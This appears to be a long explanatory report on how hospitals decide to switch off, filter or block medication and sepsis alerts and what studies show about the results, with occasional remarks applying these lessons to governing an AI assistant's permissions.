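Routine monitoring is a better reason than most for switching off an alert, because a hospital can check whether it happens. Potassium-sparing diuretics make the body retain potassium, so a patient who also takes potassium supplements can develop dangerously high potassium levels. Internists and cardiologists often wanted to switch off potassium alerts because their wards measured it routinely. Surgeons, who admitted that they did not measure it regularly, wanted to keep the alerts.

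The alert is therefore largely redundant on medical wards but useful on surgical ones. All six pharmacists would have switched it off throughout the hospital. If the hospital had asked only them, it would have removed one of its most serious warnings from the wards where staff were least likely to notice the problem.

An organization-wide setting makes sense when the answer is the same everywhere, as with the QT alert. When the answer depends on local practice, a department-level setting fits better, but the gain may be modest. Rotterdam's internists agreed on four alerts they could do without in their specialty, and switching those off would have cut the alerts they overrode by an average of 19%.

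A department-level setting can also go wrong when doctors and patients move between wards. If the hospital hides the potassium alert from cardiologists, a cardiologist called to a surgical ward would prescribe without it, even though nobody there may be measuring the patient's potassium. The setting should depend on the ward caring for the patient, because the ward does the monitoring.

Van der Sijs suggested a more precise approach, hiding the alert only if staff have measured the relevant blood level and it is within limits. The software would then check whether staff are monitoring the patient, so it would show an alert for a cardiology patient with no results but not for a surgical patient with recent normal results. Rotterdam's system could not use laboratory data in this way. Another option is to write a list for one type of ward, as a panel of Dutch intensive care experts later did.

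Administrators of AI assistants face the same problem when they set permissions by staff group, as Claude's roles do. A hospital might let cardiologists' assistants order potassium supplements because cardiology wards check the results every day. The permission would still apply when a cardiologist works on a ward without daily checks. If the assistant's software cannot identify the patient's ward, the hospital should base the permission on the least closely monitored ward where the cardiologist works, or have the assistant look for a recent result before it places the order.

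### Prescribers and managers want different things

*Facilitators and Barriers to Uptake of Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* (2025) compares the views of 14 prescribers and 20 managers at six Australian hospitals. Prescribers wanted alerts tailored to the patient's clinical situation, while managers wanted them tailored to the prescriber's seniority and specialty. Managers also thought that junior doctors gained most from alerts.

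The managers' proposal is easier to build, since a hospital already knows each doctor's grade and department. But it assumes that experienced doctors make fewer of the mistakes that alerts catch, which is doubtful if many of those mistakes come from distraction. Juniors also may not read the alerts they receive. One doctor whom Newton and colleagues interviewed recalled often choosing "advice ignored" as a junior without really understanding the reason for the alert. The prescribers' proposal requires better data, but it uses information directly relevant to the danger, such as a patient's kidney function or potassium level.

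At Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, clinicians and the people who govern alerts disagreed about what makes an alert successful. The *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* includes interviews with 15 clinicians, four members of governance groups, two clinical leads and one information systems employee. The clinicians considered an alert successful if it changed treatment or improved a patient's outcome, while the administration considered it successful if it worked as designed and gave accurate information. The information systems employee considered even 20% acceptance very good.

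Clinicians tolerated false alarms mainly about serious problems, but people involved in governance said safety leaders worried far more about missing an event than about alerting too often. One said colleagues feared that leaving out an alert could lead to a patient injury or a citation from the Joint Commission, which accredits many US hospitals. Another participant complained that the hospital turned to alerts because it was harder to improve the underlying process, for example by hiring pharmacy technicians to check medication lists.

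These attitudes make it difficult to retire an alert. A team at the hospital meets every month to review alerts that clinicians rarely accept, usually 1% of the time or less. The team takes some of these alerts back to the governance groups that approved them, but the groups are often reluctant to give them up. The hospital discontinues no more than two of its thousands of alerts a month. Participants also blamed a shortage of staff and time. The clinicians who receive the alerts do not take part in the review. Vanderbilt University Medical Center has developed a more active review process.

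The Boston study shows clearly how one institution gets stuck, but it is weaker evidence about what clinicians in general want. The researchers emailed about 444 clinicians, and only four agreed to take part. Colleagues suggested the other 11. Nine of the 15 were residents and only one was an attending physician, so the sample provides little evidence about senior doctors.

### How much weight to give expert opinion

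Experts know things that a drug database doesn't contain. In Rotterdam, only the surgeons could have said that they did not routinely measure potassium, and only a clinician is likely to know that a supposedly dangerous drug combination is standard treatment on a particular ward. But the experts a hospital consults may also have a personal interest in the answer, since a prescriber who votes to switch off an alert will be interrupted less often.

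Annoyance with alerts does not fully explain the Rotterdam results. A quarter of the respondents, all of them physicians, did not want to switch off any alert hospital-wide. One internist said, "I prefer having a bit too many alerts than too few." Respondents mentioned the number of alerts in only 22 of the 576 answers. The pharmacists, who never saw the pop-ups while prescribing, cast 64 of the 145 votes to switch alerts off. But they had to check the overrides afterward, so fewer alerts would have reduced their work too.

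Committee members may be biased in the other direction. Keeping a useless alert wastes a few seconds for each of hundreds of clinicians, but if committee members remove an alert and a patient is then harmed, they may have to explain the decision. A panel that includes both prescribers and committee members can make these interests easier to see, though its members can still agree on something false.

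Experts' confidence is also poor evidence of how well an alert works. In *A Tool for Evaluating Medication Alerting Systems*, 17 staff at Australian hospitals described how effective their alerts were. Eight gave negative answers, seven neutral and two positive, and none supported their assessment with evidence. One of the positive answers was based on a belief that the alerts' supplier documented them thoroughly.

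Hospitals can also ask the wrong people. *A Late Attempt to Involve End Users* describes a Sydney hospital of about 150 beds that consulted mainly heads of departments and units before it installed a new record system. The hospital switched on every available type of medication alert for prescribers, then soon cut them back to those classified as severe. In Rotterdam, surgical specialists left most ward prescribing to residents, so a panel of senior surgeons would have had little direct experience of the alerts.

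A hospital can get more reliable answers by asking experts about things it can verify. For example, it could ask whether a ward measures potassium within two days of starting a particular drug, and check the answer in the laboratory records, instead of asking for an opinion on whether the alert is safe to switch off. The same approach would work for an AI assistant. An administrator could ask a department who reads the assistant's messages before they go out, then look at a sample, rather than ask whether the department trusts the assistant to send them.

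### What official guidance says about withdrawing AI tools

Recent US guidance covers approving and monitoring AI tools in much more detail than withdrawing them. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, published in September 2025 by the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), recommends that each hospital set up a formal structure for overseeing AI, with technical and clinical expertise, and ask vendors how they tested their tools. CHAI is a membership group of health systems, companies and patient organizations. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *AI Governance* recommends explicit "go/no-go" thresholds and validation before a tool goes live.

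In 2026 the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification based on this work. It examines a hospital's governance and does not certify individual AI tools, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026) adds that the program does not evaluate which use cases are appropriate. A hospital could therefore earn the certificate without anyone outside it judging whether its assistant should place orders.

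When monitoring a tool, hospitals should consider how close it is to decisions about patients and what could go wrong if it performs badly, according to the Joint Commission and CHAI. Hospitals should check tools that influence clinical decisions more often than those that help with paperwork. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, recommends adding AI categories to incident reports and comparing a tool's real performance with the vendor's figures. This could reveal failures like the one in the Boston thyroid alert, which went unnoticed for years. But the monitoring section of the Joint Commission guidance does not specify a result that should lead a hospital to withdraw a tool.

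CHAI (2026) followed in May with playbooks on eight areas of governance, including managing a tool over its lifetime. CHAI's *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026), a set of slides for community health centers, advises organizations to "establish clear decommission criteria" and to use audits to decide whether to maintain, refine or retire a system. It leaves the criteria to each organization. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *AI Third Party Risk Guide* (2026), which covers outside vendors, has separate phases for responding to incidents and for ending the use of a product.

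ONC's *SAFER Guides* (2025), the US government's safety self-assessments for electronic records, added material on AI to the guide on organizational responsibilities. A separate guide covers ordering and decision support. Medicare's measures still use the 2016 versions, so a hospital can satisfy the measures without working through the AI material.

None of these recommendations specifies when a hospital should disable one capability and keep the rest of an assistant. The Kansas Health Institute's *Companion to the AI Use Policy Template for Hospitals* (2026) comes closer by helping hospitals separate allowable from prohibited uses according to risk. A hospital could, for example, let staff use an assistant to draft letters but not to order drugs. All of this guidance is American, and regulators in other countries may be more specific.

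Hospitals could also rate each capability separately by adapting the factors that CHAI uses to rate a whole tool. These factors include the consequences of failure, how hard the output is to monitor, and how much time there is to intervene if it is wrong. If an assistant drafts notes and places orders, for example, an administrator could set a stricter limit on ordering.

One of the factors is human review. CHAI rates the risk as low if a relevant expert always reviews the output before anyone acts on it, medium if the review is optional, and high if no provider reviews it. An ordering capability that needs a clinician's approval each time would therefore be low risk. This rating assumes that the clinician reads the order before approving it, and a hospital whose doctors override most of their alerts has reason to check whether they read the orders.

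## What happened when hospitals switched alerts off

In the Rotterdam interviews, clinicians said what they expected to happen if their hospital switched off an alert. Other hospitals have switched alerts off and measured the results, but mostly by counting alerts and clicks. Macquarie University's *Post-implementation optimization of medication alerts in hospital computerized provider order entry systems*, which summarizes a review of such projects, states that clinicians can benefit but that effects on patients' care are less well reported.

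### Removing a severity level at Johns Hopkins Bayview

On January 22, 2014, Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center, a 400-bed teaching hospital in Baltimore, stopped showing alerts for intermediate drug interactions. Its record system sorted interactions into mild, intermediate and severe, and had shown alerts for the upper two levels. The hospital expected the change to remove about three-quarters of its interaction alerts. The medication safety team hoped clinicians would accept more of the remaining interaction alerts and pay more attention to other kinds of alert.

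*The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Knight, Maygers and colleagues, 2019) compared the five months before the change with the five months after it. The share of medication orders that raised an alert fell from 25.6% (about 405 orders a day) to 16.0% (about 260). Clinicians accepted the alert, meaning they cancelled the order, for 5.3% of interrupted orders before the change and 7.4% after it.

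One order could raise several alerts on the same screen, so the researchers could not tell which alert had led a clinician to cancel it. They therefore looked separately at orders that raised only one alert.

| Type of alert | Alerts before | Accepted before | Alerts after | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 19,217 | 398 (2.1%) | 4,461 | 175 (3.9%) |
| Duplicate drug | 18,544 | 1,429 (7.7%) | 23,290 | 1,799 (7.7%) |
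| Allergy | 2,274 | 486 (21.4%) | 2,199 | 394 (17.9%) |
| Earlier adverse reaction | 104 | 23 (22.1%) | 208 | 56 (26.9%) |

Clinicians accepted interaction alerts at nearly twice the earlier rate, but they accepted fewer than half as many.

The acceptance rate may have risen because the intermediate alerts were removed, without anyone reading the alerts more carefully. The researchers could not separate severe from intermediate alerts in the earlier period. If clinicians had always accepted 3.9% of severe alerts, and the same number of severe alerts appeared in both periods, then 175 of the 398 earlier acceptances would have been for severe alerts. The other 223 would have come from 14,756 intermediate alerts, a rate of 1.5%. Removing the intermediate alerts would then raise the overall rate from 2.1% to 3.9% with no change in behavior.

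The other types of alert are a better test, because the hospital did not change their rules. If fewer interruptions left clinicians with more attention, they should have accepted a larger share of allergy and duplicate alerts. But acceptance of duplicate alerts stayed at 7.7%, and acceptance of allergy alerts fell. Acceptance of adverse reaction alerts rose, but the rise was small enough to be chance.

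Acceptance of allergy alerts may have fallen because the analysis included different orders, so the fall does not show that clinicians became less careful. Before the intermediate interaction alerts were switched off, some orders raised both one of those alerts and an allergy alert, so the single-alert analysis left them out. Afterward, such orders raised only the allergy alert, and the analysis included them. Clinicians may always have been more likely to override the allergy alerts on those orders.

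A larger cut might still have worked. Clinicians still saw an alert on about one order in six, and duplicate alerts made up 77% of the single alerts that remained. The software raised a duplicate alert whenever a patient had received the same drug in the past 24 hours, even if staff commonly reordered that drug more than once a day. It also showed every warning in the same font and color, just as the clinician was trying to sign a batch of orders. Knight and colleagues thought the hospital would probably have to change the alerts' appearance and behavior as well as their number. They also cited two earlier projects that reduced alerts without changing the share accepted.

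Bayview's clinicians had 22,669 fewer orders interrupted in the second period and cancelled 365 fewer orders in response to alerts. That is about 62 interruptions avoided for every cancellation lost. Whether the change was worthwhile depends on what harm those cancellations would have prevented, which the study could not measure because it did not follow patients. As at Leuven, the log also counted some useful responses as overrides, such as stopping the older drug.

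A hospital that removes an AI agent's permission prompts for low-risk actions can expect to save staff time in the same way, but it should not assume that staff will read the remaining prompts more carefully.

### Reviewing alerts one by one at Vanderbilt

Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville had 419 alerts in its record system, apart from its drug interaction checks, and reviewed some of them individually. Its Clickbusters program recruited 24 participants, many of them clinicians with training in building content for the record system, for two rounds of about three months each in 2020. McCoy, Russo and colleagues (2022), in *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support*, describe a process with ten steps:

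1. Establish when the alert appears, what it looks like and what users can do in response.
2. Check how often it appears and how often users accept it.
3. Find out who built it, why, and what has changed since.
4. Look at it from the user's side by reading override comments and contacting the people who receive it most.
5. Review the clinical evidence.
6. Decide whether the alert should exist at all, then look for improvements.
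7. Discuss the proposed changes with clinical and technical leaders.
8. Make the changes in a development copy of the system.
9. Test the alert and release it.
10. Monitor the results and share them.

The fourth step involves the people who receive the alert, whom the monthly review at Brigham and Women's leaves out. For the seventh step, the program suggests trying a change briefly or with a few users, because the hospital can reverse it if something goes wrong.

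The program sorted the alerts into 141 groups and gave each a burden score to help participants choose where to start:

Burden = total firings + 10 × interruptive overrides

The influenza vaccination alerts had 39,740 firings, or appearances, and users overrode interruptive ones 6,681 times, so their score was 39,740 + 10 × 6,681 = 106,550, the 11th highest. An alert about bronchiolitis in children scored 518 + 10 × 388 = 4,398 and ranked 58th. Each overridden interruptive alert adds 11 points because it also counts as a firing, while a passive alert adds one.

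Like an override rate, the score measures an alert's nuisance but not its benefit. It is sensible to use it to decide which alerts to review first, but it is a poor basis for switching them off.

Vanderbilt also made the work a contest. Participants earned points for analyzing, redesigning, rebuilding and evaluating an alert, multiplied by the alert's rankings for burden and complexity. The winner received a "golden mouse" trophy and a $250 gift card, and a separate prize went to the person who removed the most clicks. The second prize could encourage people to remove too much, although their changes still went through the hospital's normal approval process.

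Participants reviewed 84 alerts. They left 32 unchanged, modified 42 and switched off 10. One participant replaced an interruptive alert about high blood pressure in children with a marker beside the reading in the patient's chart. *Optimizing Hospital Electronic Prescribing Systems* describes a similar mix at a Tennessee children's hospital, where staff suppressed some interaction alerts and used patient data to filter others. The paper reports that interruptive interaction alerts fell by 40%.

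McCoy and colleagues report that Clickbusters reduced weekly alert firings by 71,227, or 15.43%. They got the percentage by adding the results of two rounds that started from different totals. Measured against the original 488,425 weekly firings, the reduction was 14.6%. More than half of the reduction came from switching off one alert about chronic care management, which a primary care physician had reviewed.

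The first round began in March 2020, when COVID-19 was changing which patients came to the hospital, so some alerts would have appeared less often anyway. The researchers adjusted for this using the unmodified alerts. If those fell by 20%, the researchers credited the program with 80% of the fall in the modified alerts.

This works for an alert that the hospital switched off, but it overstates the program's effect on an alert that the hospital only modified. Suppose a modified alert went from 1,000 firings a week to 500. A background fall of 20% would have brought it to 800 anyway, so the program caused 300 of the 500 drop. The researchers' method would attribute 400 to the program. The error probably matters little here, because the largest saving came from an alert that Vanderbilt switched off.

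Vanderbilt started the program to improve safety and reduce burnout, but the evaluation measured neither. It also reports acceptance rates only from before the program, so it cannot show whether clinicians responded better to the remaining alerts. The organizers spent about 120 hours preparing the training and data, and participants spent from two hours to more than 20. That is a modest amount of work for over 70,000 fewer firings a week, provided that none of the ten discarded alerts was preventing harm.

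### Why before-and-after comparisons can mislead

Bayview and Vanderbilt each compared the periods before and after a change. *Systematic review of clinical decision support interventions* (2013) found some form of this design in 61 of 78 studies, while only 12 were randomized trials. The design is popular partly because the record system has already stored the data. Its main weakness is that other changes between the two periods can affect the result.

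Sometimes a hospital makes another change while it is cutting alerts. Northern Light Health's *Reducing Medication Errors by Revamping mCDS Alerting* (2023), an award submission from a hospital system in Maine, reports 63% fewer nuisance alerts and 38% fewer medication errors. But the hospitals also added several alerts for drugs they had not previously monitored, and the drop in errors may be due to those new alerts rather than the cuts.

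Many of Bayview's residents (doctors still in specialist training) also had several more months of experience in the second period, because it ran from January to June. They may have made fewer mistakes for an alert to catch, or become quicker to dismiss alerts they recognized.

Another problem is regression to the mean, in which an unusually bad figure tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. Hospitals often act when their figures are at their worst. If a hospital overhauls its alerts after a month with unusually many medication errors, the next month will probably have fewer even if the overhaul did nothing. *Effect of team training and monitoring*, a study of failed vacuum-assisted births, acknowledges this problem in its own results. The hospital introduced training after 19% of the more difficult attempts had failed, so the later improvement probably overstates what the training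 achieved.

A before-and-after study can also make an alert look dangerous. *Impact of an Alert-Based Inpatient Clinical Decision Support Tool* (2025) examined a warning about drugs that can prolong the QT interval, the heart-tracing change described earlier. The alert had no detectable effect on drug-induced QT prolongation, but after it was introduced, patients' odds of dying in the hospital were 43% higher and their odds of dying within a year were 79% higher.

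It is hard to see how an alert could cause deaths a year later without affecting the heart problem it warned about. Doctors might have switched patients to worse drugs, but the two groups of patients probably also differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. The periods were very unequal, with 477 patient encounters for the antibiotic azithromycin before the alert and 14,951 after it. If a hospital had removed the alert and seen the same figures in reverse, it might have concluded that the removal saved lives.

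Comparison sites help expose this kind of error. *Prospective application of theoretical implementation frameworks to improve health care in hospitals* reviewed hospital improvement projects and found larger apparent effects in studies that only measured results before and after the project than in the few that also had a comparison site, probably because some of the improvement was happening at hospitals without the projects too.

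*False Dichotomies and Health Policy Research Designs* recommends two stronger designs that do not require randomization. One compares the change in outcomes at a hospital with the change at similar hospitals over the same period. The other is an interrupted time series, in which researchers take many measurements before and after an intervention and look for an abrupt break from the earlier pattern. If medication errors had been falling by 2% a month for a year and kept falling at that rate after the hospital removed an alert, the continued decline would not be evidence that removing the alert reduced errors.

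If its software allows, a hospital can switch off an alert on half its wards first and compare them with the rest. It can also hide the alert from clinicians while the software keeps recording when it would have appeared. Pharmacists could then review those patients' charts for harm. Bayview's analysis would have been much more informative if the researchers had known which orders would have triggered an intermediate alert after January 2014.

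### Hospitals with and without interaction alerts

*The impact of drug-drug interaction alerts on drug-drug interactions and patient harms*, an Australian study by Baysari, Li and colleagues, had the comparison group that Bayview lacked. Five hospitals in two states introduced electronic medical records, and two of them switched on drug interaction alerts. Pharmacists reviewed more than 2,000 patients' charts from six months before and six months after the new records arrived. The three hospitals without alerts show what electronic records did on their own, so any additional change at the other two is more likely to come from the alerts.

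The pharmacists first identified potential interactions, meaning pairs of drugs that a reference work lists as interacting, and then judged which were clinically relevant. A single dose of a painkiller, for instance, may be listed as interacting with a patient's regular medicine but pose almost no danger. Three-quarters of patients had a potential interaction during their stay, and 48% had a clinically relevant one.

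Of the 37,229 potential interactions, 200 harmed a patient, or about one in 186. Introducing alerts did not significantly change the rates of clinically relevant interactions or harm.

If the 223 acceptances that disappeared from Bayview's single-alert orders had involved interactions of average Australian risk, they would have prevented about one harmful interaction in five months. The true number could be higher, because clinicians presumably cancelled the orders that worried them most, or lower, because some may have cancelled an order and then placed it again.

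*Electronic medical record-integrated opioid-related drug-drug interaction alerts and associated harm* (Young, Baysari and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at 1,144 patients from the same five hospitals who received an opioid and at least one other drug. Interruptive alerts were associated with 45% lower odds that a patient had a potential opioid interaction. The estimated odds of a clinically relevant interaction hardly changed. They were 6% higher with alerts, with a plausible range from 28% lower to 55% higher.

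Prescribers therefore seem to have responded to the alerts mainly by avoiding combinations that posed little danger. They may have found these easier to replace and kept the riskier ones because patients needed both drugs. A hospital that counted only potential interactions would have judged the alerts a success.

The evidence about harm is weaker. Only 11 of the 1,144 patients were harmed, most of them by an opioid interacting with another drug that depresses the central nervous system. With so few cases spread over five hospitals and two periods, the study could have missed even a large reduction in harm. The broader comparison has the same problem to a lesser degree. Baysari and colleagues conclude that current alerts do not prevent clinically relevant interactions. Their results support this conclusion better than they support any claim that the alerts prevent no harm.

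Results from other controlled studies are consistent with this. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) combined eight studies, seven of them randomized trials, with 43,413 patients in total. Alerts changed prescribing modestly, but the reduction in the harmful interactions they targeted was small enough to be due to chance. The difference in deaths, 0.14% with alerts and 0.07% without, could also have been due to chance.

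These results make it more plausible that a hospital could safely switch off many interaction alerts, but they do not prove it, because they come from adding alerts rather than removing them. The Australian prescribers had worked without these alerts until the new records arrived. Clinicians who have had an alert for ten years may have stopped checking for the interaction themselves, and would be more likely to miss it if the alert were removed. Averages can also hide a few valuable alerts among many useless ones. Baysari and colleagues recommend a narrow set of alerts that take account of the patient's circumstances. A Dutch intensive care trial took a similar approach, and AONL's *Tailored ICU alerts lead to decrease in high-risk DDIs* reports that staff gave 12% fewer high-risk drug combinations.

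### When Michigan paused its sepsis alert

Sometimes a hospital has to switch off an alert quickly because conditions have changed. The University of Michigan's hospital used the Epic Sepsis Model, an AI system that estimates how likely a patient is to develop, within six hours, sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The model produces a score from 0 to 100, and Michigan's nurses received an alert when it reached 6. In April 2020, three to four weeks after the hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient, nurses reported far too many alerts and the hospital paused them.

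Wong, Cao and colleagues later checked the nurses' impression against records from Michigan and three other health systems (*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, 2021). They compared two weeks, one three weeks before each system's first COVID-19 case and one three weeks after. The number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, because hospitals had cancelled planned surgery. But daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, and reached 1,504 two weeks later.

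Cancelled surgery explains only part of the rise. Patients who come in for planned operations are usually less ill than other patients and less likely to trigger an alert. If the hospitals had lost only patients who triggered no alerts, the same 953 alerts would have come from 14% of the remaining patients, but the actual figure was 21%. The rest of the rise must have come from sicker patients, false alarms or both.

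*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy et al., 2021) attributes the shutdown to false alarms caused by dataset shift, which occurs when a model performs badly because its current patients differ from those in the data used to develop it. Before the pandemic, fever was a useful sign of bacterial sepsis. It became a less reliable sign once many patients had fevers from COVID-19, and the model could not account for the change.

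This explanation is plausible, but Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy. Karandeep Singh, who headed Michigan's clinical AI committee and worked on both papers, mentions sicker patients as well as dataset shift in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. The hospital had reason to pause the alerts under either explanation, because even accurate alerts are of little use if nurses have no time to respond, and the hospital responded to sepsis alerts on the assumption that the infection was bacterial.

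None of the three accounts reports whether staff recognized sepsis later or missed more cases during the pause. Michigan's experience shows that a hospital can quickly switch off an AI alert when staff report a problem, but it provides no evidence that doing so was safe for patients.

Finlayson and colleagues list changes that should prompt a hospital to recheck a model, such as new laboratory equipment, a software upgrade, a merger that brings in different patients, or a new disease. The hospital could then, for example, retrain the model or deactivate it temporarily. They also suggest running a model silently before using it in a new setting, so that staff can compare its predictions with what happens to patients. A hospital could do the same during a pause and bring the alert back once its predictions were reliable again.

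Hospitals still need these checks after a model is updated. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) tested the second version of Epic's model on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems. The model's performance varied considerably between institutions, and most of its alerts were still false alarms. The study advises each hospital to test the model on its own patients and find ways to silence unnecessary alerts.

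An organization that uses an AI assistant also needs to be able to pause one capability quickly, and staff need an easy way to report that something has changed. If the assistant places orders, the hospital should decide in advance who will place them during a pause and make sure those people still know how.

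## Randomised trials of blocking and filtering alerts

A randomized trial avoids much of the uncertainty in Bayview's and Vanderbilt's before-and-after comparisons by randomly assigning clinicians, wards or patients to the new arrangement or the old one. Both groups go through the same staff changes, flu seasons and software upgrades, so a difference between them is more likely to come from the alert.

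### Blocking a drug combination in Philadelphia

Patients who take the anticoagulant warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic, are much more likely to bleed. According to Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, the epidemiologist Brian Strom considered this one of "the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter". Clinicians tended to ignore ordinary pop-ups, so in August 2006 Strom's team began testing a nearly hard stop at two of the university's hospitals.

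The researchers randomly assigned half of 1,981 clinicians, nearly all of them residents, to the block. When one of these clinicians ordered either drug for a patient already taking the other, or ordered both together, they saw a message that the system could not process the order because of a significant interaction. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, the clinician could get past the block by stating in the order that the antibiotic was for preventing Pneumocystis pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly affects people with weak immune systems, or by phoning a pharmacist instead of using the ordering system.

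The other half of the clinicians worked with the hospitals' usual safeguard, in which a pharmacist phoned the prescriber about the risk.

The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the group with the block, and after 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the other group. The measure may have favored the block, because a pharmacist's call could come after the ten minutes, but the gap is large.

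The university's ethics board nevertheless stopped the trial in February 2007, a few weeks early. In the group with the block, two patients had gone without the antibiotic they needed and two without warfarin they needed. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports delays of up to three days. Penn Medicine reports that none of the four patients came to harm.

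The same board had rejected the trial at first because its members thought the block would obviously help, so withholding it from half the clinicians would be unethical. They later approved the trial on condition that the researchers monitored patients for harm. Without that monitoring, the hospitals might have adopted the block based on the 57.2% figure.

### How a block can succeed on its own measure and still fail

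The trial counted any order not repeated within ten minutes as a success, whatever the reason. Its log could not distinguish a doctor who reconsidered and chose another antibiotic from one who went to see another patient and forgot to phone the pharmacy. Strom thought this kind of distraction had probably caused the delays, according to International Business Times.

The delays were rare compared with the changed orders. Clinicians facing the block gave the desired response, leaving the drug unordered, after 111 of their 194 alerts. At the other group's rate, they would have done so after about 26. The block therefore produced about 85 extra desired responses, or roughly 21 for each delay.

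In an editorial about the trial, David Bates of Brigham and Women's Hospital argued that patients who needed the antibiotic faced more risk from the delay than from taking both drugs, because the antibiotic is the best treatment for some serious infections. But if a delay was only a few times as dangerous as the combination, the block could still have done more good than harm. The trial can't show whether it did, because its main results measure orders, not bleeding. Four delays are also too few for a precise estimate, since the true average for a trial of this size could plausibly be anywhere from one to ten.

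The Hokkaido researchers looked only for harm from drug interactions, so they would have missed a patient who suffered because a doctor gave up on a drug the patient needed.

An administrator who disables an AI assistant's ordering capability should likewise check that staff are placing the orders it used to handle.

### What an exception route has to provide

According to Penn Medicine, about 300 patients a year received both drugs at the two Philadelphia hospitals, sometimes with good reason, as in patients with HIV. A block on the combination therefore needs a quick way to make exceptions for those patients.

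In the trial, doctors could bypass the block on screen only if they were prescribing the antibiotic to prevent one kind of pneumonia. Those who wanted it to treat an infection had to phone, even though their patients probably needed it more urgently. A hospital designing such a block should list the legitimate reasons for prescribing the combination beforehand and make the urgent ones at least as easy to enter as the routine ones.

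The phone route also relied on a busy doctor remembering to call after the software rejected the order. It would be safer if the block automatically notified a pharmacist, who then had to contact the doctor and either release the order or agree on another drug. The pharmacist would then be responsible for the unfinished order instead of the doctor, and would need authority to release an urgent dose, including at night. The hospital could also review any blocked order that had neither a replacement nor an exception after an hour.

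By 2010 the Philadelphia hospitals were relying on pharmacists' calls to prescribers rather than the block. If a pharmacist fails to reach the doctor, the patient may take both drugs for a while, whereas under the block the patient went without one of them if the doctor forgot to call. Which failure is worse depends on the drugs. Strom recommended saving hard stops for cases such as a doctor prescribing isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause birth defects, to a pregnant woman. A few days without acne treatment would do her little harm, so blocking the drug by mistake would be much less harmful than failing to block it.

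An action that an AI agent needs permission to take can stall in the same way if the request goes to someone who has finished their shift. The hospital needs to decide who receives the request next and how soon.

### Showing only high-risk alerts in Dutch intensive care

Nine Dutch intensive care units tested a milder restriction, showing doctors interaction alerts only for drug pairs that experts considered high-risk. The trial, published in 2024, included 9,887 patients who each received at least two drugs.

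*The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring* (Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2019) describes a plan for a panel of intensive care doctors and hospital pharmacists to rate drug pairs in an online questionnaire and then discuss them at a meeting. A pair counted as relevant if doctors should always avoid it, or if it required monitoring beyond what intensive care patients normally receive. Intensive care staff watch their patients continuously, so some combinations that would be risky on an ordinary ward are acceptable there. *Potential drug-drug interactions in the intensive care* (Bakker, 2023) reports that the panel judged 40% of the pairs it assessed not relevant.

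The trial used a stepped-wedge design, in which units switch to the new alerts in random order until all of them have switched. All nine units were to start with their existing arrangements, and one was to switch each month.

| Month | Units with the new alerts | Units with their old arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 9 |
| 2 | 1 | 8 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 10 | 9 | 0 |

In month 5, the researchers could compare four units that had switched with five that had not, and each unit with itself in earlier months.

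Bakker and colleagues chose this design partly because they thought it would be unethical to withhold alerts from doctors who were used to them. But most of the data on the new alerts come from later months, so an improvement that was already under way could be mistaken for an effect of the alerts. The researchers planned to adjust for such a trend if necessary, but expected little change over ten months.

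Patients received an average of 26.2 high-risk combinations per 1,000 drug administrations with the new alerts and 35.6 without them, a 26% reduction. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the units and their patients, the reduction was 12%, with a plausible range of 5% to 18%. The adjusted reduction was less than half the unadjusted one and below the 20% the researchers had hoped for when they calculated the trial's size.

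Bakker also reports better monitoring and shorter stays in intensive care, but the main result is a count of risky combinations, most of which do not injure anyone.

### Removing weak alerts and introducing good ones

Only five of the nine units had interaction alerts before the trial. In those five, the researchers switched off alerts for the pairs that the panel had judged irrelevant. The other four units received interaction alerts for the first time. A hospital that wants to know whether switching off alerts judged irrelevant helps would need the result for the first five units alone.

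The 12% reduction is an average across all nine units. If each unit counted equally, it could have come from a 27% reduction in the four units that gained alerts and no change in the five that lost some, or from a reduction of about 22% in the five and no change in the four. The researchers planned to consider adjusting for earlier alert use. That adjustment would allow for units with earlier alerts having fewer risky combinations from the start, but it would still produce a single estimate for the whole trial. Separating the effect of removing alerts from that of introducing them would require an estimate for each group, and both estimates would be imprecise with so few units in each.

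Doctors in every unit also received training on the new alerts, which may explain some of the improvement. Before the switch, each unit received two reports comparing its rate of interactions with the other units' rates. If those reports led doctors to prescribe more carefully straight away, they would have reduced the apparent effect of the alerts.

The trial therefore supports combining training with a short list of alerts that experts choose for a particular type of ward. It is weaker evidence for only removing alerts, which at Bayview did not lead clinicians to accept more of the other types.

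A hospital could introduce an AI assistant's ordering capability in a similar way, one ward a month in random order. It could then compare wards that have the capability with wards still waiting for it, and every ward would eventually get it.

### A kidney alert that seemed harmless

*Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) tested an alert that did not block any actions. Acute kidney injury, a sudden fall in the kidneys' ability to filter the blood, affects about 15% of hospital patients. It usually causes no symptoms, and clinicians record it in fewer than half of cases. Many health systems had already introduced alerts for it, assuming that patients would do better if doctors noticed it.

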